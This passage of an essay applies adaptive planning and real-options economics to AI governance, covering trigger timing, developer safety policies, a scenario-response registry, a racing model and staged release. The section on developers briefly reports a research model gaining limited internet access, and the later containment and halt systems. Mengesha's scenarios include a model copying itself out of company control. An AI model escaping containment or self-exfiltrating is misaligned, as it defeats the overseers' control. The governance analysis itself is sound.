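In 2023 the agency still expected to need the new Barrier by 2070, but it brought the decision forward by ten years to allow enough time for planning and approval, having learned that its lead time was closer to 30 years than 20. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. Officials who could once have started that planning in 2035 now have to start between 2025 and 2030, even before allowing for construction.

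The agency published the latest review on August 6, 2026, when it added a summary of its 15-year monitoring to its online collection, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Within two weeks, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times story that senior officials had told ministers London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than expected, and the officials thought closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A replacement would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

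If the new barrier really takes 30 years, the agency has to choose sometime between 2020 and 2030, and part of that window has already passed. Closures would also reach the limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that nobody has worked out how to pay for the new barrier. Some people inside the agency doubt that enough landowners will cooperate for the upstream walls to be raised.

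On these figures, a government following the 2012 plan would have made the decision 20 to 30 years too late, and one following the 2023 update would make it 10 to 20 years too late. The reviews have helped a lot and have kept every option for the new barrier open, but London may still be behind schedule. The agency underestimated both how soon it would need the new barrier and how long it would take to get one.

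### Where to put the trigger

The sea rises by a few millimeters a year, so an error in the trigger costs the Environment Agency time that it can partly recover. Many measures of AI grow by multiplying. Let L be the dangerous level of an indicator, D the time it takes to double, and T the lead time of the response. The response will be ready just in time if it starts when the indicator reaches

Trigger = L × 2^(−T/D)

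If the indicator doubles every four months and the response takes 12 months, the indicator will double three times while people prepare, so the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time shortens to two months, the indicator will double six times, and the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of that level.

| Lead time | Trigger if the indicator doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 2 months |
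|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 8 months | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

If the sea starts rising twice as fast, a town has to double its safety margin to keep the same warning time. If the growth rate of an exponential indicator doubles, the planner has to square the fraction of the critical level at which the trigger is set, so a trigger at a quarter of that level moves to a sixteenth. METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed makes such a change in growth rate quite plausible.

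Suppose a government needs new controls in place before AI systems can do a month's software work, about 160 hours, on their own. If the controls take a year to set up, the trigger should be when systems can do 20-hour tasks if the task length they can handle doubles every four months, but 2.5-hour tasks if it doubles every two. The best system had already passed 2.5 hours by May 2026, even on METR's stricter measure, which uses an 80% success rate.

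Now suppose the government sets its trigger at 20 hours, and the doubling time falls to two months just as AI systems reach that level. The systems will reach 160 hours six months later, but the controls will take another six months to be ready. By then, the systems will be able to handle tasks eight times as long as the government meant to allow.

Lead time must also include the time it takes to notice and decide. If evaluators need three months to test a new system and officials need a month to act on the result, a 12-month response takes 16 months in total. The trigger then falls from 1/8 to 1/16 with the slower doubling time, and from 1/64 to 1/256 with the faster one.

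Review cycles have the same effect. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies write if-then triggers in advance and review them every three or six months. That is much more often than most governments review anything, but an indicator that doubles every two months still grows eightfold between six-monthly reviews. By comparison, the sea at Southend rises by less than two centimeters between the Environment Agency's five-yearly reviews. Nobody has tested Xavier's proposed framework.

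Measurement error can also use up the whole margin. METR's 95% interval for the leading model of early 2026 spanned a factor of about 12. With a four-month doubling time, that would leave a planner with about 15 months of uncertainty about when AI had passed the trigger.

Setting the trigger very low would help, but it would also cause more false alarms, because many indicators that reach 1/64 of a dangerous level will never reach that level. If starting a response costs $1 million and being caught without one costs $20 million, the government should start when it sees more than a 5% chance of needing it. At a 10% chance, starting is clearly the right decision, even though it will look like a waste of money nine times out of ten.

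Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, defend acting early on incomplete evidence when harm can spread exponentially. Delay then multiplies the harm, while the downsides of acting early usually just add up. They compare it to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. For example, a regulator could tighten safety standards after worrying interim results from tests of a model, instead of waiting for the final report. The argument is strongest for AI systems closely connected to other systems, such as those that run infrastructure, and much weaker for harms that grow slowly or that people can reverse.

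A planner can limit what a false alarm wastes by dividing the response into stages. At the low trigger she starts the slow, inexpensive parts, like drafting legislation and hiring a few specialists, and she leaves the expensive parts for a higher trigger. She can also make the response itself faster, but this usually requires having staff and powers already in place. With a two-month doubling time, cutting lead time from 12 months to four moves the trigger from 1/64 to 1/4 of the dangerous level, by which point she will have much better evidence that the danger is real.

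### AI developers near their triggers

The leading AI developers already have plans of this kind. Their safety policies list dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with making biological weapons, and set a threshold for each. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. In pathways terms, the current action is to develop and release models with today's safeguards. Capability tests are the signposts, and a model that reaches a threshold triggers a move to stronger safeguards. If those safeguards aren't ready, the policies have also included commitments to withhold the model or stop work on it.

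In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, considers these triggers effective within their limited scope. The policies specify who decides and what evidence the company must record. In 2026 the public got its first real look at how companies behave when a trigger is close.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The Next Web reported in November that the organizers of a public statement against the company cited this decision. As Mengesha notes, Anthropic had already said that it could lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed a threshold without them. He regards this as the kind of open, conditional rule that companies should have, except that it loosens a commitment and does nothing to limit the damage.

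The argument for such a rule is reasonable, since the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and three careless ones continue. But the pause was the final fallback for a company whose safeguards weren't ready. Without it, the company has to work out what else to do once it reaches that point, when it will be under the most pressure.

Anthropic then declared that it had met a different threshold, the one in its policy for AI that speeds up AI research. This threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

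This is good trigger design because a company that waits to observe a dangerous speed-up has no lead time left. Including expectations has much the same effect as setting the trigger at a fraction of the dangerous level. The weakness is that the company itself decides what it expects. In its November review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, so the declaration might well have come sooner if someone else had been monitoring the signpost.

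OpenAI paused model training twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts), Axios reported that month. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The trigger for the September pause was an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, rather than a score on a capability test.

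OpenAI described what it changed afterward in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

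OpenAI has cut the lead time for stopping a model to 35 seconds, counted from when someone gives the order. If it takes a week to notice a problem and two days to agree on what it means, the total is still nine days. Stopping the model also only gives time for a further response, such as a new safeguard, which could take months to build.

The sample is only two companies in one year, but OpenAI carried out pauses that lasted about two weeks and that it could end when it chose, while Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have stopped it indefinitely as its competitors caught up. At one doubling every four months, an 11-day pause delays a developer by less than a tenth of a doubling. Outsiders should probably expect developers to honor triggers that cause little delay, and be suspicious of promises that could cause a long one unless something besides the company's own policy enforces them.

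### Mengesha's registry of if-then plans

Mengesha mainly objects that the policies focus almost entirely on prevention. Each company has planned how to stop its own model causing harm, but hardly anyone has planned how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments will respond together if that fails.

He gives examples that fall between the existing thresholds. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, and nobody would be sure how dangerous it was. Long conversations with a model might slowly cause psychological harm to people in a vulnerable group. In each case, the people who needed to act together would first discuss the problem during the crisis.

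Other fields have agreed on some of this in advance. Nuclear agencies use a common scale to classify accidents, so they don't have to argue over terms in an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report serious outbreaks within a fixed time.

For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. Companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps. It might find that three organizations were all relying on the same cloud provider to shut something down, and that the provider had no plan to do so.

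The plans would have standard formats and dates, and sensitive ones could stay confidential. To discourage empty promises, the authority could give companies with good plans better access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

To support the idea, Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know the exact threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapses, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. He argues that each player doubts that the others will pay enough. The registry would reduce that doubt by showing what other organizations intend to do. But it would do much less to reduce uncertainty about the threshold, which is what the games varied.

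The bonds would also have to be very large, because a company that expects to earn billions by carrying on won't stop to save a few million dollars. And a developer that knows when its rival plans to pause could use that time to get ahead.

Mengesha acknowledges several other ways it could fail. Organizations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for actual preparation. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. He doesn't expect a worldwide agreement, and would start with one country, a pair of allies or a group of laboratories.

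A minimal version needs some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It would cost little compared with a large forecasting program, and the exercises would show fairly quickly whether the plans were any good. Even without bonds, a dated public filing would make it more embarrassing for a company to change its trigger just before reaching it.

### How pathways fail

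An indicator can jump over its trigger. Kolt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath problems when earlier models had solved 2%. If 25% had been the dangerous level and the planner had set her trigger at one eighth of it, or about 3%, the score would have gone from below the trigger to the dangerous level in a single step, without warning. The formula works only for indicators that grow fairly smoothly, so a careful planner watches several indicators and keeps something in reserve for jumps.

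Other signposts exist, but outsiders can't see them. METR could assess the pace of Anthropic's research because it had access to internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means a government that uses the speed of AI research as a trigger can't check that speed for itself, whereas anyone with a tide gauge can check the sea level at Southend.

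Thresholds also tend to move when they become inconvenient. Mengesha explains that companies resist fixed thresholds because a written trigger takes away managers' discretion, and vagueness is useful in dealing with regulators and competitors. False alarms then give people an excuse to relax the standard. Public bodies face less pressure, since the Environment Agency has no competitor that could overtake it while it spends money on flood walls. Yet the Barrier's end date has moved too. Its engineers planned for it to last until 2030, the agency later extended that to 2070, and its officials now seem to think 2050 to 2060 is more realistic. A later date is always easier to accept, though there is no sign that anyone extended this one under pressure.

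Some experts don't want precise triggers. Kolt and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act lets regulators change parts of the rules but doesn't specify what information should prompt a change. They think this can be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance and detailed rules will miss the one that matters. Xavier would instead have stricter controls switch on automatically.

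The choice should probably depend on who holds the discretion and what they stand to lose. A company in a race has strong reasons to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor, so its triggers should be precise. A regulator with no stake in the result can have more discretion, though it may use it to put off a decision. Either could fix a trigger for starting a review and taking the first cheap steps, and leave the expensive decision to judgment. The Thames plan works roughly this way, with projections setting a deadline by which people have to choose the barrier.

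Monitoring is the part people are most likely to neglect, and fisheries have the longest record of it going wrong. The fisheries scientist Carl Walters helped invent *adaptive management*, in which managers treat policies as deliberate experiments. For example, they might allow heavy fishing in one area and light fishing in another to learn how much a stock can bear. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), he reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef.

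Most had failed in that nobody ever carried out the experiment. The few experiments that did go ahead had serious monitoring problems. Walters gave three reasons: there was too little money for the extra measurements, decision-makers would not admit how uncertain they were, and too few people were willing to do the long, complicated work of running such a program.

His verdict is especially damaging because he had spent decades promoting the method. It doesn't fully apply to adaptive pathways, because managers find it hard to justify an experiment that deliberately overfishes part of a reef, whereas the Environment Agency only has to measure the river and change its dates. But all of his explanations could apply to AI. A funder can announce triggers in an afternoon, but somebody then has to pay for monthly tests for years, even when nothing happens.

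Mengesha expects underfunded indicators to decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. The Thames program has had lapses. The agency canceled a survey of public attitudes to flooding because of the pandemic, and it published the updated plan it had promised for 2022 in April 2023. A delay of a few months hardly matters when the indicator is sea level. But if an indicator doubles every two months, six months without a reading would use up the entire margin of a trigger set at one eighth.

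## Real options: the value of being able to act later

Monitoring an indicator is useful only if somebody can still act when it reaches the trigger. Economists call that ability a *real option*, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly action after learning more. In finance, a call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, a company that owns an empty plot of land can build a factory there if prices rise and leave the plot empty if they don't.

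### Why waiting can be worth something

Suppose a government can either preserve a forest or clear it for farming. If it preserves the forest, it can still clear it next year, but if it clears the forest now, it can't bring it back. It doesn't know how valuable the forest is, because nobody has studied most of the species in it, but it will know more in a year. Arrow and Fisher analyzed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry did so the same year.

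Cost-benefit analysts often chose the plan with the higher average value, as Fisher (1997) admits to having done himself in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. This method undervalues preserving a forest, because a government that keeps the forest this year can still clear it later if it turns out not to be valuable.

Let B(0, θ) be next year's benefit from a standing forest, B(1, θ) the benefit from farmland, and θ whatever the government will have learned by then. The usual method understates the value of preserving the forest this year by

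Option value = E[max(B(0, θ), B(1, θ))] − max(E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)])

This has the same form as the value of perfect information, but only a government that still has the forest can benefit from it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $900,000 and would earn $100,000 this year. From next year it will earn either $150,000 or $50,000 a year forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected net value of $200,000, so the standard advice is to build. But if the company waits a year, it can find out which figure is right and build only if it is the higher one. Waiting has an expected net value of $341,000 today, even though the company gives up the first year's income.

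Fisher shows that the two calculations have the same structure. Waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, and what she learns is valuable only if she can still change her decision. Economists have since found technical differences between the two concepts, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis. But both require uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn.

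### An irreversible rule for AI

A government is considering a rule for AI developers. The rule has an unrecoverable cost of 40, in made-up units, and would prevent a harm of 100 if the harm is real. There is a 50% chance that it is.

Compared with doing nothing, imposing the rule now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. If the government instead waits a year and finds out whether the harm is real, it will impose the rule only if needed. That is worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30. The option to wait adds 20, because the government avoids spending 40 in the half of cases where the rule would be useless.

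But the government may lose the chance to act during the year, either because the harm has already happened or because the industry has become too powerful to regulate. If the probability of this is q, waiting is worth 30(1 − q), and acting now is better once q exceeds two thirds. So a government that cares only about the average result should wait even if it sees a 50% chance of losing its opportunity.

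This conclusion assumes that a year is enough to settle the question. The table shows what happens if the evidence can be wrong, with the same error rate whether or not the harm is real.

| How often the new evidence is right | Value of waiting if the government can still act | Act now if the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 67% |
| 90% | 25 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 50% |
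| 70% | 15 | 33% |
| 60% | 10 | 0% |

Waiting has no advantage if the evidence it brings is right only 60% of the time. Evidence about AI could easily be that weak, because a government might learn a lot in a year about what current models can do but very little about whether it needs the rule.

The example also assumes that none of the cost can be recovered. Suppose the government could repeal the rule after a year and recover half of the 40. With perfect evidence, acting now would then be worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20, which is better than waiting if q exceeds one third. An expiry date or an easy way to repeal a law therefore strengthens the case for passing it early. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment that policymakers can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They would combine this flexibility with a cautious approach to regulation, because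 some of the possible harms are close to existential.

### Adding lead time

So far the government has been able to impose its rule instantly. Suppose instead that it needs three years to prepare a response, and that transformative AI arrives at a constant hazard rate of 10% per year. The chance that AI hasn't arrived after T years is e^(−0.1T), so the response has a 74% chance of being ready in time. If the government starts two years late, that chance falls to 61%.

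If it learns nothing in those two years, the delay reduces the expected net value of the response by 18%, so any response worth starting later is worth starting now. The choice is harder if waiting would reveal whether the response is needed. The next table uses the same harm of 100, with a 50% chance of being real, and assumes that two years would be enough to find out whether it is.

| Cost of the response | Value of starting now | Value of waiting two years and starting only if the harm is real |
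|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 11 | 26 | 26 |
| 40 | −3 | 14 |

The government should start now if the response costs less than about 11, and otherwise wait until it knows that it needs the response. Below that cost, the extra chance of being ready is worth more than the money the government might waste.

Dividing a response into stages can also make it safer to postpone the later work. If the early steps cost 5 and shorten that work from three years to one, the government can act sooner on what it learns.

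### The Mombasa dam

Engineers can estimate the cost of flexibility much more reliably than AI planners can. *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning* (Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek, 2019) examines how large a dam to build for Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models consistently project that the region will get warmer, but some project that it will get wetter and others that it will get drier.

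The city could build a small dam, a large one with 50% more capacity, or a small one designed so that engineers could raise it later. The researchers simulated 1,000 possible climates over the rest of the century. Every 20 years, the simulated planner updated its expectations based on the weather so far and decided whether to expand. They also considered a future in which the city needed twice as much water, which was more than the river could supply, so it would have to add a desalination plant to the large dam.

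| Project | Design chosen most often | Cost of the large design | Cost of the flexible design if expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, with future costs discounted by 3% a year | Flexible, in 90% of simulations | $99.2 million | $148.8 million |
| Dam, without discounting | Large, in 80% | $99.2 million | $148.8 million |
| Desalination plant, without discounting | Flexible, in over 80% | $232.2 million | $255.5 million |

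Discounting favors flexibility because it lowers the present value of costs the city can postpone. Without discounting, the large dam is usually the better choice, because it costs only 30% more than the small one and raising a dam later is expensive. Engineers can add capacity to a desalination plant in modules, so the extra cost of expanding one later is much smaller.

Fletcher and colleagues also compared regret across a dry, a moderate and a wet climate, using the 3% discount rate. The small dam's largest regret was $77 million, because the city would run short of water in the dry climate. The large dam's was $19 million, and the flexible dam's was $4 million.

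Yet the planner expanded the flexible design in no more than 10% of simulations in each of the three cases. By 2100, Mombasa would most likely have paid for an option to expand the dam that it never used. The flexible dam could still have been the right choice, just as insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. An AI safety funder who judges preparations only by whether anyone used them will cut many that were worth having.

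The study also gives her a reason to build some projects at full size immediately. If expanding one later would cost much more, she may do better to pay for the larger version now, even if she probably won't need it. But her problem differs from Mombasa's in important ways, because the simulated planner could wait 20 years between decisions and nothing the planner built affected the rainfall.

Flexibility doesn't always save much. In *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties*, Fletcher (2018) found that flexibility reduced expected costs by 9% to 28% in Mombasa, Melbourne and Riyadh. The OECD found few attempts to measure option value in environmental policy. One of them, a study of forests in Costa Rica, concluded that uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but that uncertainty mattered much less than getting ordinary estimates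 of the forest's value right.

### Two arguments about AI law

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators who haven't acted yet hold a real option. They can see where problems arise and then write a better rule, whereas a rule they write too early may be wrong. People who want new AI laws often point out that technology moves faster than legislation, but Rinehart sees the same gap as a reason for patience.

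Rinehart also thinks waiting is safer than it looks. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and product recalls. He thinks critics who say the risks are too great to wait overlook these tools. He adds that speculative risks call for federal law instead of rushed state laws, and that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks.

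Existing law is a reasonable backstop for fraud or discrimination, where courts can compensate victims and companies can fix their products, but it is much less useful for irreversible harm. Detecting an existential risk helps only if somebody can respond before the harm occurs, and Rinehart doesn't explain who would respond or how long it would take. In the lead-time example, he assumes the response takes almost no time to prepare.

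In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree with him that governments shouldn't write detailed rules for technology they don't understand. Their example is a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also warn that rules are harder to change than people expect. But they argue that governments must build the capacity to regulate now if they are to act usefully when they learn more.

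The argument rests on four assumptions. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The fourth assumption separates them most clearly from Rinehart. If it is correct, a government that does nothing for five years will be less able to act in year six. This fits the lead-time calculation, in which the cheap response should start immediately and the expensive one should wait. Waiting also differs from preventing others from acting. Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to bar US states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, because Congress passes so few laws that it would probably not have reversed the ban.

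They call the strategy "radical" because they think governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they say, the remaining 5% justifies it many times over. This goes too far, because the value of a 5% chance of helping depends on how much the measure would help, and some measures would help only slightly. Experts and legislators' attention are also scarce, so a government that accepted all four assumptions would still have to decide what to do first.

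### Objections from both sides

People who want strict regulation now can use option theory too. In the forest example, the irreversible step was clearing the land, so the value of waiting favored leaving the forest standing. If building very powerful AI is irreversible, the same logic favors delaying the AI rather than the regulation. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming if they don't cut them. An analyst has to include both irreversible steps, because including only one favors delaying that one.

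Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk, because authoritarian states would continue AI research. They add that advanced AI could prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic, and that new technologies have usually been beneficial in the long run. That record is weak support, because people could usually correct their mistakes with earlier technologies. They argue more convincingly that a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future, and that its supporters should back capacity-building in the meantime. A ban would need inspectors and good information anyway.

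This leaves open when a government should stop waiting. Winter and Bullock accept that strong regulation may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't specify what should trigger it. A reader responding to Bullock (2026), a short version of the argument published in July, called this the harder problem. Without a trigger, officials can say at every stage that they are preserving their options.

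Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency with new powers and staff will look for reasons to use them. The standard theory assumes that the owner of an option uses it only when doing so is worthwhile. Suppose that in the first example the government would still impose its rule half the time after learning that the harm wasn't real. The value of waiting would then fall from 30 to 20. If the government would always impose the rule, the value would fall to 10 and waiting would have no advantage.

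Winter and Bullock concede that agencies could abuse new authority, and they recommend oversight by elected officials. They say most of their proposals would give governments information and expertise rather than power over companies. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Bullock adds that companies may come to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

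The oversight may be weaker than Winter and Bullock hope. Another reader pointed out that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, which could make it harder to build an expert staff at the agency. Some libertarians would rather let private bodies regulate AI companies. Winter and Bullock support a role for such bodies, but note that the leading proposals still need a capable government office to license and supervise them.

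### When a rival can act first

A government usually doesn't have to worry that somebody else will use its option to regulate. An AI developer has less freedom to wait, because a rival may release a powerful system first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a race between two players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

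Leader = (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

Follower = S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

Here V is the value of safe AGI, π is the probability that AGI is safe, and S is the share of V that the follower gets. If AGI isn't safe, each player loses D in a catastrophe. The leader also pays a deployment cost, I.

A player who expects the rival to deploy compares these two payoffs. Both include the expected damage, (1 − π) · D, so it cancels. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) · π), however large D is.

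Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player 100, deployment costs the leader 10, and the follower gains nothing. Leading is then better than following if AGI is worth more than 20, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 120. If it is worth 60, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region", because players race there even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the damage to 200 extends the region to 220, but players still race whenever AGI is worth more than 20.

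Tan assumes that the players are identical, care only about average results, and suffer equally in a catastrophe. More importantly, Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Waiting then gives up the prize without reducing the risk. If neither player deployed in the example, both would get 0 instead of −30 and −50. A player confident that the rival would hold back would therefore do better to hold back too.

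This makes the race partly a problem of trust. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study found cooperation could be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeded the advantage of going first. He argues that his model applies once the race is underway and each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may describe the present situation, but it depends on what the players believe, which could change.

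Believing that you are more careful than your rival makes things worse, because it gives you another reason to deploy first. In the example, if a player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, the value of deploying first rises by 10. This increase grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI could have the strongest motive to race.

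Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Developers could put up money before deployment and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. To fully correct the incentives, the sum would have to be twice the damage a catastrophe would do to each developer, which he admits is impossible for an existential risk. Developers could also agree to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to get about 45% of it to remove the leader's reason to deploy too early.

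Verification could restore some of the value of waiting. If each side could confirm that the other was at least a year from being able to deploy, it could spend that year on safety without being beaten to deployment. But a player who saw that its rival was almost ready might rush to deploy first, so Tan would combine verification with prize-sharing. For a country in this position, good information about its rival's progress could be worth more than a better forecast of when AGI will arrive.

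He also predicts that a serious but survivable AI disaster would not stop the race by itself, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of the damage, which cancels out. This seems too confident. A disaster could also convince each side that the other was now willing to stop, and in his model only the fear that its rival will deploy gives a player a reason to race below the break-even value.

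### Learning by testing

In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. People can learn some things about AI by waiting for other researchers to publish, but they may learn others only by letting people use a system, which means accepting some risk to find out how large it is.

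Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how a regulator should handle an AI system that may be harmful. The developer can first release the system to a limited number of users, and a larger test gives a better chance of learning whether it is harmful. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefits, the regulator should allow full release immediately. Otherwise it should require a limited test and then either approve the system or order the developer to withdraw it.

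Suppose a system would provide benefits of 40 if everyone used it, but has a 50% chance of causing a harm of 100. Releasing it to everyone is worth −10 on average. Now suppose a regulator first allows 5% of users to try it. If benefits and harm are both proportional to the number of users, the test loses 0.5 on average. If the test reveals whether the system is safe, the regulator can approve it only in the half of cases where it is, which makes the whole plan worth 19.5 on average.

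Economists often recommend taxing harm instead, so that the developer has to consider the damage it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. The prospect of paying for damage later won't deter a developer that expects none. The regulator could tax expected damage in advance, but the right tax would depend on the developer's beliefs, and the developer would have a reason to lie about them. A limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

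In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release, partly to learn about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of the test they have in mind. Anthropic did this voluntarily, though, and the regulator they envision could also refuse the wider release.

Their model has a single developer, so it leaves out the pressure to race. It also assumes that a small test does little damage. If one user could cause the entire harm, for example by using the system to make a biological weapon, the 5% test would be worth −28, and it would be better never to release the system. If the developer can't reverse its first release, the regulator should approve or forbid the system based on what it already knows. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to test the model before publishing them.

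Tests also have to teach something useful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skills the company gains are worth more than the pilot costs, and high uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari also finds that when AI is improving quickly, a company may do better to postpone a system it can't easily upgrade. The same could be true of expensive safety tools that work only on current models.

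### When there is no option

Almost any delay can easily be described as keeping an option open. Tewari cites a 2004 article by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argued that the term "real option" should apply only when there is a credible right to act, a limited possible loss and a genuine decision to make later.

A ministry that plans to license AI developers "if necessary" doesn't have a credible option to do so if it has no legal authority and no prospect of getting it in time. A pilot program doesn't leave a real decision for later if its managers would expand it whatever the results. Nor does a safety test if the company has promised customers a release date and would keep to it even after a bad result.

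The comparison with finance is most misleading about losses. Someone who buys an option on a share can lose only what she paid for it, but a government that waits to regulate AI can lose far more than it spent on preparing. In the first example, even with a 50% chance that the opportunity to act will disappear, waiting has an average value of 15, compared with 10 for imposing the rule immediately. But waiting leaves a 25% chance of suffering the full harm of 100, while imposing the rule immediately leaves none.

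## What adaptive capacity in AI safety consists of and what it costs

A ministry that wants to be able to act on AI later needs someone to notice problems, and officials with the authority, money and prepared plans to respond. These take very different amounts of time to build, and most deteriorate if nobody maintains them.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to organize such preparations for AI. It describes harm as a chain of steps in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most work on advanced AI tries to interrupt the first two steps, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and works on the later steps.

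Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can help *avoid* the attack by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. To *remedy* a theft, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so a foreign buyer doesn't know which to trust.

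Bernardi and colleagues expect the later links to matter more as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. No regulator could supervise everyone who will eventually be able to afford a given capability. The argument is weaker for the newest and most powerful models, which only a few companies can build at any one time.

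They call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether the responses worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include absorbing and recovering from shocks. A funder should keep the two meanings apart. A hospital with a backup generator can get through an AI-caused blackout without any warning or change of plan, whereas a testing institute is useful only if somebody acts on its results.

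### The working parts

The table gives rough estimates for a national government that starts with nothing.

| Part | Time to build | Main cost | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | 1 to 2 years | Some staff time at AI companies | Definitions go out of date, or a new government drops the rules |
| Expert staff | 1 to 3 years | Salaries that compete with industry | People leave, and their knowledge ages within months |
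| Testing institute | 1.5 to 2 years | £60 million a year in Britain | Models outgrow the tests, or developers stop giving access |
| Legal powers | 1 to 3 years | Legislators' time | Thresholds age, and courts narrow the powers |
| Drafted policies | Weeks to months | A few salaries | The officials named in them move on |
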